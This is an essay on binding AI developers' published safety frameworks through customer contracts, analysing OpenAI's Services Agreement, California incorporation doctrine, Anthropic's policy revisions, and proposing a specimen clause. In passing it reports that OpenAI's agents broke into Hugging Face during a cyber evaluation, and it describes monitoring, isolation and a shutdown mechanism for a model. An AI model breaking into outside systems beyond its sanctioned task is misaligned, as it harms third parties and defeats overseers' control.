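# Making AI developers' published safety frameworks binding through customer contracts

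## What safety frameworks promise and what customer contracts say now

A safety framework is a published policy in which the developer of an advanced AI model says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write and interpret their own framework and revise it when they see fit. They also sell businesses access to their models under ordinary commercial contracts, which contain promises that a court or an arbitrator will enforce.

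A customer could ask the developer to promise, in the purchase contract, to follow its own safety framework. A developer that broke its framework would then also breach the contract, and the customer could act without waiting for a regulator. How much this would change depends on what the frameworks contain and how contracts treat them now. OpenAI's standard terms leave its frameworks out, with one arguable exception.

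### What a framework contains

Most frameworks follow the same sequence. The developer defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It runs evaluations, tests meant to show how close a model is to that threshold. Someone inside the company then decides whether the model has reached it. If it has, the company must add stronger safeguards, and the framework names the people or committees who judge whether they are good enough.

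OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It describes three tiers of capability for every risk except manipulation. For cyberattacks, a Tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that keep small groups from attacking at scale, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches Tier 3 if, for example, it can build zero-day exploits (working attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not know about) for many hardened critical systems without human help.

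OpenAI treats the tests as proxies and decides the tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It then weighs the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy the model until it has added enough protection. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

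OpenAI also has an older and better-known document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2, of 15 April 2025, tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The two documents overlap, but OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which public authorities enforce. The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go further than the law requires. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" when it announced the newer document. The two may define catastrophic risk differently. A customer who wrote "OpenAI's safety framework" into a contract would therefore leave room for a dispute about which document it meant.

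Events in the summer of 2026 showed what crossing a threshold involves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a cyber evaluation. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It applied its strictest isolation rules to all Astra workloads and kept a significant number of them paused until engineers had moved them to secured environments.

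In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* to bring these safeguards together. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment on 18 November. Training takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI has a mechanism to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It is unclear whether these safeguards are the promised successor to version 2 of the framework or an addition to it.

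Anthropic (2023) first released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The core rule in earlier versions was that if a model reached a given capability threshold, Anthropic had to move up to a stricter standard of security or deployment. Version 3.0, of February 2026, completely rewrote the policy and introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which list detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all the models Anthropic has deployed. The policy still includes thresholds. The one for AI research, for example, concerns AI that would compress two years of progress in overall AI capabilities, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

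The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, is partly responsible for oversight under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Version 3.3 of the policy took effect on 26 May, and Anthropic issued version 3.4 in July. The roadmap changes on its own schedule. In April Anthropic replaced the goal of launching a set of ambitious research projects with more detailed goals, because it had already launched the projects. A contract that named only the Responsible Scaling Policy might not cover the roadmap.

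Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, has a similar structure. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and ties them to measures for protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) and limiting misuse after release.

### When a published policy becomes a promise to a customer

None of these documents is a contract. Under California's Civil Code, a contract needs parties able to make one, their consent, a lawful object, and consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange for what it gets. A developer that posts a framework on its website has made a public statement. When a customer later pays for the model, the framework is part of the deal only if the purchase contract incorporates it.

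Lawyers usually make a separate document binding through incorporation by reference, in which the contract names the document and its terms become terms of the contract. California's law matters most because OpenAI applies it to all business customers except the US government and those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In a leading California decision on the doctrine, *Shaw v. Regents of the University of California* (1997), a plant breeder at the university's Davis campus had signed a patent agreement that referred him to the university's patent policy, which then gave inventors half of the net royalties. The university later adopted a less generous scale and wanted to apply it to his strawberry varieties. The California Court of Appeal held that the agreement had incorporated the policy and that the university owed him the original half.

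The court applied a three-part test. The reference to the other document must be clear and unequivocal. The contract must call that reference to the other party's attention, and that party must consent to it. Both parties must know the document's terms or be able to obtain them easily. The contract need not use the word "incorporate", so long as it guides the reader to the document.

A safety framework would easily pass this test. Anyone can download it, and the developer can hardly claim to be unaware of a policy it wrote. The clear reference condition needs care because OpenAI has two overlapping documents and Anthropic has a policy, a roadmap and a series of reports. A good reference gives the title, version number and date.

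The date matters because policies change. Fixed-version incorporation adopts the document as it stood on a stated day, so its author's later edits do not alter the contract, whereas current-version incorporation includes those edits. The plant breeder won because the court held the university to the policy he had agreed to. If he had agreed to the policy "as amended from time to time", the university would have had a much stronger argument. California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract. That duty restrains a party that uses the power to amend to cheat the other side, but it would probably not stop a developer from making an ordinary, reasoned revision.

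Even a perfectly drafted reference adds only the framework's existing words to the contract. Much of a framework is description or forecast. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and says they may evolve substantially. Incorporating that sentence gives the customer a contractual statement that the tiers may change. To create an obligation, the contract itself must say that the developer will comply with the framework, and the framework must contain something definite enough to comply with.

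### The documents in an OpenAI contract

OpenAI sells to businesses under its Services Agreement. The clause numbers below are from the edition marked 050125. The current public text took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The agreement is one of several documents that make up the contract, and section 16.2 ranks most of them in case they conflict.

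| Document | What it covers | Rank in a conflict | What happens when OpenAI changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order Form | Services bought, length of term, any minimum spend | 1 | Needs a new order |
| Service-Specific Terms | Rules for particular products | 2 | New version applies from the next order or renewal |
| Services Agreement | Warranties, liability, termination, disputes | 3 | Does not affect order forms signed before OpenAI gave notice |
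| Usage Policies; Sharing and Publication Policy | What customers may do with the models | 4 | New version applies from the next order or renewal |
| Data processing addendum | Personal data | Not ranked | OpenAI sets this out in the addendum |
| Security Measures | How OpenAI protects the service | Not ranked | New version applies at once; customer may leave if it is materially weaker |

Two exceptions apply across the table. OpenAI can make legally required changes at any time, and a customer who starts using a newly launched service accepts the terms in force for that service.

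A negotiated safety promise belongs in the Order Form, which outranks everything else. Adding the promise to a purchase order would not work, because section 16.1 voids any terms in a customer's purchase order.

Section 16.1 also incorporates "the OpenAI Policies", which section 17 defines as the Service-Specific Terms, the Sharing and Publication Policy and the Usage Policies. The list is closed, so it excludes both of OpenAI's frameworks, including the *Preparedness Framework*.

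OpenAI's superseded *Business Terms*, which the company's archive dates to November 2023, used looser wording. The policies they incorporated included "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing". A customer could have argued that this covered a published safety framework. A weakness in that argument is that OpenAI's incorporated policies mostly govern what customers do, and a customer who breaks them can lose access to the service.

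The rest of section 16.1 is an entire-agreement clause, which keeps the frameworks out of the contract. Under it, the contract replaces all earlier or simultaneous agreements, communications and understandings on the same subject. If an OpenAI salesperson wrote to a bank during negotiations that the company always follows its *Preparedness Framework*, and the bank relied on that when it signed, the clause would exclude the statement from the contract unless it also appeared in the Order Form. OpenAI also disclaims all warranties that the agreement does not expressly state, which would defeat most attempts to imply such a promise.

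The opening of the January 2026 entire-agreement clause, as ConductAtlas quotes it, matches the 050125 edition. A version for federal agencies, marked as approved by the US General Services Administration on 30 April 2026, has the same closed list of policies. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule on changes in the federal version, under which no material update takes effect until both parties sign it.

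OpenAI does make binding promises about other documents it writes. In section 5.1 it agrees to comply with its Security Measures, a document on its website. It may revise them, but if a revision materially reduces the security of the service as a whole, the customer may end the contract. The customer has only five business days from the update to do so, and that section doesn't require OpenAI to tell the customer about the update. Federal agencies have five business days from the day they learn of it. Section 5.3 makes another company document, the OpenAI (2025) data processing addendum, part of the contract.

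The strongest protection covers OpenAI's indemnities in the Service-Specific Terms, which are promises to cover certain legal claims against the customer. Section 13.1 incorporates the indemnities as they stood on the day the contract began, and OpenAI may not materially reduce the customer's protection without written consent. OpenAI offers these terms to everyone in a standard form. It leaves its safety frameworks out of that form, but it could include them with similar wording.

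When a customer buys OpenAI's models through a reseller, the Order Form is between the customer and the reseller, though it still ranks above the other contract documents. A safety promise in that form would come in the first instance from a company that neither trains nor tests the model, and whether it also bound OpenAI would depend on the authority OpenAI had given the reseller. A cloud provider that sells a developer's models under its own terms adds another contract to check. For any of these sellers, and for Anthropic and Google, whether a safety promise is binding depends on the list of incorporated documents, the entire-agreement clause and the breadth of the warranties in their own contracts.

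### Could a framework come in as "Documentation"?

OpenAI's agreement has one clause that might make its safety frameworks binding. In section 12.1, OpenAI warrants that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". The agreement defines Documentation as "the documentation OpenAI provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available", without listing specific documents or limiting the term to technical manuals. OpenAI publishes its frameworks and its system cards, which are reports released alongside a new model that set out its test results and safeguards. A customer could therefore argue that the warranty covers both, though this reading is not settled law.

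The case for a broad reading starts with the wording. OpenAI defined its policies with a closed list but left its definition of documentation open, so it could have written a narrower definition of documentation if it had wanted one. Only if the meaning is still uncertain after a court has applied the other rules of interpretation does section 1654 of California's Civil Code apply. Under that section, a court should read the language against the party who caused the uncertainty, and OpenAI drafted the form. The rule carries less weight when two large companies have negotiated the text.

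However, software contracts usually use "documentation" to mean user guides and technical references, and OpenAI's other uses of the word fit that meaning. Usage limits, for example, are those it describes in the Order Form or the Documentation. OpenAI's *Service Terms* require customers to use its programming interfaces according to "the applicable documentation", with a link to the developer site. A court would also hesitate to read a general word as including a safety policy that OpenAI had carefully left off its list of incorporated policies.

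The harder obstacle is that the warranty promises only that the *services* will conform. A service can conform to a description of itself, such as a statement that it accepts documents up to a certain length. But most of a framework describes the developer's conduct, such as which tests it runs before release, who reviews the results, and when it holds a model back. If OpenAI released a model without a required evaluation, the product the customer received might still match every published description of it.

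For this reason, a system card is a better candidate than a framework. If OpenAI stated in a system card that the released model runs behind filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, and later switched the filters off without changing the card, the service would no longer match the card's description of it. The customer would still have to show that the difference was material. The claim would also depend on the card staying unchanged, because the definition of Documentation isn't tied to a date and OpenAI could publish a corrected card. Customers have even less protection with models that OpenAI labels as previews or early access, because OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services.

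It may be a long time before a court rules publicly on this point, because OpenAI's standard terms require private arbitration for nearly all disputes. A single arbitrator decides each case, and the decision does not bind later cases.

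## The case for writing the framework into the contract, and a clause that does it

OpenAI's standard terms leave its safety frameworks out, and the argument that they are included as "Documentation" may well fail. A customer who wants a framework to bind the developer will therefore have to negotiate a clause to that effect. Nobody seems to have proposed such a clause in print, at least not one that requires notice before the developer weakens the framework and provides remedies if the developer breaks it. Parts of the case for one appear in writing on AI governance and in lawyers' and consultants' advice to corporate buyers.

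### Why a customer might ask

The main complaint about the frameworks is that outsiders cannot hold a developer to them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, from the rules on sentencing software in American courts to frontier developers' voluntary commitments, on six criteria from political theory. The voluntary commitments scored worst and failed on four of the six, including accountability. For Rost, accountability requires that outsiders can see what the company does, that the company has to justify itself before a competent body, and that this body can impose consequences. Rost finds that the commitments meet none of these conditions: "No forum exists before which labs must justify safety decisions," and "Commitments are revised unilaterally."

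Rost's main example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025. Outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, and no external body could object, demand reasons or impose a penalty. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's newer power to request outside reviews changes this only partly, since Anthropic set up the Trust.

The ratings are one analyst's judgments. Rost also concedes that the commitments may fail because they are voluntary rather than because the models are so capable. That concession helps the case for contracts, because two companies can replace a weak arrangement with a stronger one, but no agreement will enable people to evaluate a model more capable than they are.

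A purchase contract could meet each of Rost's conditions to a limited extent. The customer would learn what the developer was doing from notices and certificates, an expert could hear the developer's explanation, and the customer could end the contract. Only companies that bought the product could use this forum, and their concerns may differ from the public's.

A right to leave would also change the developer's incentives. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, expects voluntary commitments to erode because any company that slows down loses ground to competitors that don't. Gallagher blames a system where "companies write their own safety rules and then judge their own performance", not the people involved. At present, a developer that weakens its framework gains speed and risks some bad press. If large customers could leave without paying out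 their contracts, it would also risk revenue.

A customer can enforce a developer's promise to it, but the public has no such promise to enforce. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, gives the public some protection. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just common practice. Voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, can therefore carry legal weight even without a statute. A court might treat a developer's own framework the same way. But tort law, in the words of a Lawfare article, "empowers people who have been harmed" to sue, so someone has to be harmed first.

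Suppose a developer skips an evaluation that its framework requires and releases a model that turns out to be harmless. Nobody has a tort claim, but a customer whose contract includes the framework has a claim as soon as the developer releases the model, because skipping the evaluation breached the contract.

Under OpenAI's standard agreement, only the customer could bring that claim. Section 16.10 rules out third-party rights, so the people who use the customer's product could not enforce the promise. Section 15.6 bars class actions, so each customer would have to bring its own case.

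Using contracts in this way has some scholarly support. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes private law, meaning contracts, as "a foundational part of the legal solution to AI safety and control". It criticises the current focus on legislation for overlooking how much economic activity contracts already govern, with enforceable rules and remedies for breaking them. The argument is about contracts in general, so applying it to safety frameworks is a further step.

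Buyers' advisers have taken a similar step with other documents. Redress Compliance, which advises companies buying software, warns them not to rely on a vendor's trust page, the web page describing how it handles data. Like a safety framework, such a page binds the vendor only if the contract incorporates it. Quantilus' *AI Safety Promises Are Changing Here's How to Protect Your Organization* drew a similar lesson from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped a blanket commitment not to proceed without guarantees. An article in the National Law Review recommends that AI contracts require vendors to be open about model updates, safety incidents and material changes.

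The closest existing wording comes from Atonement Licensing, which recommends a clause requiring advance notice of changes to a vendor's safety and content policies. The purpose of that notice, however, is to give customers time to adapt, because a change in a model's filters can stop their applications from working. Customers with that concern worry at least as much about stricter safeguards as about weaker ones.

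Published contract templates don't supply the missing clause either. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, Intellectual Property Owners Association, July 2026) offers customer-friendly terms on subjects from data ownership to refusal rates but does not mention a developer's safety framework. The opening clauses of the Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), which cover supply, testing and system requirements, also do not mention one.

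The argument from responsibility has less written support. A bank that pays a developer $2 million a year to use its model also helps fund the next one. On this view, the bank shares some responsibility for how the developer builds that next model. The share is small, since one customer provides little of the developer's revenue, and few people hold a bank responsible for how its electricity supplier behaves.

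The request is small, since the customer asks the developer only to keep the safeguards it has already announced and to give warning before dropping one. Customers also have a practical reason to ask. A bank's risk committee, for example, may cite the framework when it approves the purchase, and it would then need to know if the framework changed.

Combining a voluntary promise with a penalty has some theoretical support. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied a game-theoretic model of developers' behaviour. Punishing all unsafe behaviour, whatever the developer had promised, could produce socially unwanted outcomes, while voluntary commitments backed by sanctions produced beneficial outcomes in every scenario. A safety clause has this structure, because the developer chooses to sign it and the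 customer has remedies for a breach. However, one customer's remedies may not be large enough to work like the sanctions in the model.

### What OpenAI already promises about documents it can revise

A developer can make binding promises about a document it needs to keep revising, as OpenAI already does for its Security Measures and for the indemnities in its Service-Specific Terms.

Both promises carry better remedies than most others in the agreement. Normally neither side can recover indirect losses such as lost profits, but section 14.1 makes an exception when OpenAI breaches section 5.1, its promise to comply with the Security Measures. Total damages are still usually capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The indemnities have no liability cap.

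Under section 5.1, a customer who objects to weaker Security Measures can only leave, but section 13.1 lets the customer veto material cuts to the indemnities. A veto works for indemnities because OpenAI can owe one customer the 2025 terms and another the 2026 terms. It can't develop one model under two different safety frameworks, so a veto over the framework would let a single customer block a revision that affects everyone. The specimen clause therefore fixes the text at the signing date, as section 13.1 does, and lets the customer leave if the developer weakens it, as section 5.1 does.

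Copying section 5.1 word for word would keep its five-day deadline and its lack of notice. It could also make leaving expensive. Under section 11.3, any unpaid minimum spend falls due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer terminated "for cause", which the agreement does not define. A permitted update to the Security Measures isn't a breach, so OpenAI could argue that a customer who left because of one still owed the rest of its minimum spend. A useful safety clause has to rule out that argument.

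Section 2.3 of OpenAI's agreement also requires OpenAI to email the customer if an update materially reduces the functionality of the service, and the customer may then terminate. OpenAI has no equivalent duty when it weakens a safety framework.

The precedents show that a developer can promise to follow a document it controls without giving up the power to revise it. They are weaker evidence that a developer would make the same promise about safety, because the Security Measures protect the customer's data and the indemnities protect its money, whereas a safety framework mostly protects people who are not parties to the contract.

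### The specimen clause

The specimen clause is the author's illustration, and no developer has agreed to it. It is written for a customer that buys directly from the developer and puts the clause in a signed order form.

1. Schedule A contains the Developer's safety framework as published on the signing date. Schedule A forms part of this contract.
2. The Developer will follow the commitments listed in Schedule B for all its models, including models that it does not supply to the Customer.
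3. The Developer will give the Customer 60 days' written notice, with reasons, before it weakens a listed commitment. The existing commitment continues to apply until the 60 days end.
4. Each year an officer of the Developer will certify in writing whether the Developer has kept the listed commitments. The Developer will promptly report any departure from them.
5. If the parties disagree about whether the Developer has breached or weakened a listed commitment, a neutral expert will decide the question in confidence.
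6. If the Developer breaches or weakens a listed commitment, the Customer may end this contract without penalty. The Developer will refund prepaid fees for unused services and release the Customer from any remaining minimum spend. For a breach, the Developer will also credit the Customer with 10% of annual fees.
7. The Customer has no claim against the Developer for withdrawing or restricting a model in order to comply with a listed commitment.
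8. This clause prevails over the entire-agreement clause and over the Developer's policies.

Part 1 incorporates a fixed version of the framework. The attached copy settles which document the parties meant and gives them a text to compare with later versions. If they renew the contract, they can attach the newer version or keep the old one.

Schedule B lists the parts of the framework that are definite enough to comply with. For a customer of OpenAI, the list might include OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and its practice of recording why it considers that risk acceptable. The list would leave out the loss-of-control tiers that OpenAI calls exploratory.

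Drawing up the list also forces the parties to look at the framework's exceptions. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points to a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy that allowed Anthropic to lower its own required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or came close to passing, a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. A customer who had simply attached that version to the contract would have accepted the exception too. With a list, the customer can ask the developer to drop the exception, or at least knows it is there.

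Part 3 lets the developer weaken a commitment in its framework if it gives 60 days' notice. After the 60 days, the weaker commitment applies and the developer is not in breach, although the customer may leave. If the developer gives no notice, the original commitment still applies, and any departure from it is a breach for which the developer also owes the 10% credit. Strengthening a commitment requires no notice. For instance, the restrictions OpenAI placed on its Astra model in August 2026 added safeguards, so OpenAI could have imposed them at once under this clause.

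Sixty days' notice is a compromise between 30 and 90 days. Section 16.13 of OpenAI's agreement generally gives customers at least 30 days' notice of updates to the agreement or policies that OpenAI judges will materially affect them, while Bridge and colleagues suggest 90 days' notice before a provider stops supporting a model version on which a customer relies. The customer needs time to read the reasons, question them and test another supplier. The duty to give reasons matters because it makes the developer justify the change to a customer who can act on the answer.

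*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders, including customers, often cannot tell whether a company is following its framework. The officer's certificate in part 4 addresses this problem. A certificate is weaker evidence than an audit, but the officer who signs it has good reason to check first. Bridge and colleagues likewise ask an authorised officer to certify that the provider has deleted data. They also ask for notice of security incidents within 24 hours, or 72 hours as a fallback, and the parties could use either figure to define "promptly".

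Part 5 keeps the dispute private because the evidence may include test results that would help an attacker or a competitor. Under OpenAI's standard terms, the parties would first spend up to 60 days trying to settle informally and then go to a single arbitrator. An expert in model evaluation is better placed to decide a narrow question, such as whether the developer ran a required test. But the public would probably never learn the answer. Section 10 of OpenAI's agreement already stops either party from making public statements about the agreement without the other's permission. The public would benefit only if the prospect of losing a dispute made the developer more careful.

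Part 6 lets a customer leave without losing its prepaid fees or owing the rest of its minimum spend. Suppose a customer signs a three-year order with a minimum spend of $2 million a year, paid annually in advance, and the developer weakens a commitment halfway through the second year. If the customer left under OpenAI's standard terms, it would lose $1 million in prepaid fees and immediately owe $2 million for the third year. Under the specimen clause, it would get the $1 million back and owe nothing more. If the developer had breached the commitment, the customer would also receive a $200,000 credit.

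In this example, the right to leave is worth $3 million, or fifteen times the credit, to a customer who can easily switch suppliers. Its value falls with every system the customer has built around the developer's model.

Refunds and credits of this kind are familiar in software contracts. Under section 13.3, OpenAI refunds prepaid fees if it ends a contract because of an infringement claim. The model terms from Bridge and colleagues include credits of 10% to 50% of a month's fees when a service is unavailable too often. A credit of 10% of annual fees equals 1.2 months' fees, more than twice the highest of those credits.

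Part 7 protects a developer that does what its framework requires, because other customer-friendly terms can penalise it for doing so. Bridge and colleagues, for example, suggest letting the customer stay on a fixed model version for at least twelve months, during which the provider may not replace or materially change it. They also suggest limiting how often the model refuses permitted requests. If the developer then found that the fixed version had crossed a capability threshold, without part 7 withdrawing it would breach the first term, and adding strict filters might breach the second.

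The Society for Computers & Law's supplier-friendly terms are a precedent. They let the supplier use a "circuit-breaker" to stop the system when it reasonably considers this necessary, with no compensation or refund for the customer.

Customers may find that too harsh, since they could keep paying for a model they can't use. Terms.Law proposes a compromise for models that go offline because of a law or government order. The customer gets no service credits, but the downtime counts towards its right to terminate, and it stops paying after a stated period. The parties could adopt the same rule for safety withdrawals. The developer would then lose some income by complying with its framework, but would not owe the customer anything for doing so.

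Part 8 prevents the rest of the contract from cancelling the clause. Because the order form ranks first in OpenAI's agreement, a safety clause placed there would also override the standard terms on arbitration and minimum spend. The customer needs an order form signed by both sides, because orders placed through an automated web page are not protected against OpenAI's later updates.

### Why the promise covers models the customer does not buy

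A narrower clause would apply only to the service the customer buys. Developers would probably find that easier to accept, but it would miss much of what the frameworks are for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found twelve developers with such policies. The policies' shared elements include security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Both apply before a model reaches any customer, and a developer may never sell the model concerned.

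In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cyber evaluation, and in August it paused the Astra workloads, which were not part of any service on sale. A clause limited to purchased services would not have covered either event, but part 2 would have let a customer ask whether OpenAI had kept its listed commitments. OpenAI might have kept them, since whether a break-in is a breach depends on what the framework promised.

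A developer could also avoid a narrower clause by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use and selling a smaller one. It could then follow the framework for the smaller model and ignore it for the other. The customer would receive a compliant service, but its fees would help fund work that broke the developer's published commitments.

The contract can include promises about models the customer never bought, even though some may object that those models are none of the customer's business. Contract law does not require a promise to concern the goods or services being sold, and parties can agree to any lawful promise that each side finds worth making. The customer would find it harder to show a financial loss if the developer broke such a promise, which is partly why part 6 includes a fixed credit.

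The broad promise also makes the clause more powerful and harder to get a developer to accept. If a hundred customers, each paying $2 million a year, had the same clause, one breach affecting a model that none of them used would entitle them to a total of $20 million in credits. All of them could then leave, which would cost the developer $200 million in annual revenue. A clause that covered only purchased services would expose the developer to far less, because most customers use only some of its models.

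### Buying through a cloud reseller

Some businesses buy a developer's models from a cloud provider or another reseller. The seller cannot honestly promise that the developer will follow its commitments or certify that it has. It can warn the customer of a planned change only if the developer warns the seller first.

The best solution is a separate letter in which the developer promises the customer that it will follow the listed commitments, give notice, provide the officer's certificate and accept the expert's decision. The customer's agreement to buy through the reseller can count as consideration for these promises. The reseller would still have to agree to the refund and the release from minimum spend, because it holds the money and the customer's spending commitment is to the reseller.

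Without such a letter, the reseller could promise to obtain the same commitments from the developer and pass on any notices. The customer would then have a claim against the reseller, which would have to pursue the developer. Many resellers would refuse to answer for conduct they can't observe. The customer also could not count on enforcing the reseller's contract with the developer directly. California law lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties made it expressly for that person's benefit, and OpenAI's customer agreement excludes such rights.

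Bridge and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their terms for providers that build products on another company's model. The provider must tell the customer which model it uses, summarise the material restrictions on its use, and report changes to its upstream licence that could affect the customer. The reporting duty concerns the right to use the model, but the parties could extend it to changes in the model developer's safety framework.

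If the reseller will agree to very little, the most useful term to ask for is the right to end the contract when the developer weakens its published framework. The reseller can confirm the change without the developer's test results, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. Confirming a breach of the framework, by contrast, requires evidence held by the developer.

Leaving may also be easier when the customer buys through a cloud provider that sells models from several developers. If the customer's minimum spend covers all the provider's services, the customer can switch to another developer's model and still meet its commitment. If the minimum applies to one developer's models, the provider has to release the customer from it, as in part 6, or the right to leave will be of little use.

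## The developers' case for free revision, and what a duty of notice would change

Under the specimen clause, a developer may weaken its safety framework if it gives 60 days' notice and lets the customer leave. Developers have reasons to want more freedom. Anthropic has explained them most fully, because in February 2026 it gave up the best-known commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It removed both the phrase and the promise to pause from version 3.0. Anthropic now separates the plans it will carry out whatever its competitors do from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

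### Why developers want to keep revising

Anthropic calls its safety policy a "living document", and the policy's first year shows why. The 2023 version required tests every three months. Anthropic later disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and said its staff had used the time to improve the tests. The same version required a safety buffer so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, but Anthropic found that it could not measure the buffer with confidence. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the buffer with a looser requirement. A customer with the 2023 text in its contract could have claimed a breach over the three-day delay, even if the delay improved the tests.

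Thresholds also proved harder to apply than Anthropic expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

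Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, gives the same example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025 because it could not rule out the risk. Nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues from competition that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one pauses, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that in the present political climate a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Some of the older commitments may also have been impossible for one company to keep alone. Anthropic cites RAND, an American research organisation,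 which judged that no one can currently secure a model against the most capable state attackers without help from national security agencies.

Binding commitments can also discourage candour. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, which gave it a reason to avoid that finding. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were at first critical of the rewritten policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their blog post for the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. A contract would make the candour problem worse, since the developer could also have to pay refunds and lose customers after an awkward finding.

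Freedom to revise can also lead to more caution. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. The specimen clause would not have hindered this decision, because a developer can always do more than it promised.

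Most of these arguments support a right to revise, but not a right to revise without warning. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before Anthropic published it, so the company had ample time to give 60 days' notice. He also denies that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, and he wants revision to involve some friction, though less than the 2026 rewrite did. A duty of notice would provide a modest amount of friction. Anthropic's board must already approve changes, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company could send the notice on the day of that vote.

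The competition argument is the hardest to reconcile with notice. According to Mathur, Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. The 60-day notice period would be longer than that delay. A developer could keep working during it, but if the old commitment was to hold back a model until a safeguard was ready, the developer would have to hold it back for the whole period. A developer could start the 60 days early if it had planned the change, but not if a competitor had taken it by surprise.

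Developers might also respond to binding contracts by promising less. Anthropic already describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments. If customers could enforce the rest of its safety policy, Anthropic's lawyers would have a reason to move more of that policy into the roadmap.

### Whether customers should have expected the change

Many readers had taken the earlier policy to be unconditional. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Karnofsky anticipated this reaction and argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

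The reply is accurate, but it fits the later versions better than the first. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 warning covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened it into the exception for less careful competitors that also appeared in version 2.1. That exception was in a footnote, although the commitment it qualified was in the opening sentence.

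Williams and Freund find that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct it. Karnofsky also wishes the original policy had given less of an impression of a unilateral commitment. Many readers were therefore reasonably surprised in 2026 when Anthropic used the right it had reserved. A contract would address this by recording which commitments the developer can withdraw and on what terms.

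### Commitments that depend on competitors

Version 3 still contains promises to delay a model (in Appendix A), but they depend on what other developers do. The main ones apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

One promise is that Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

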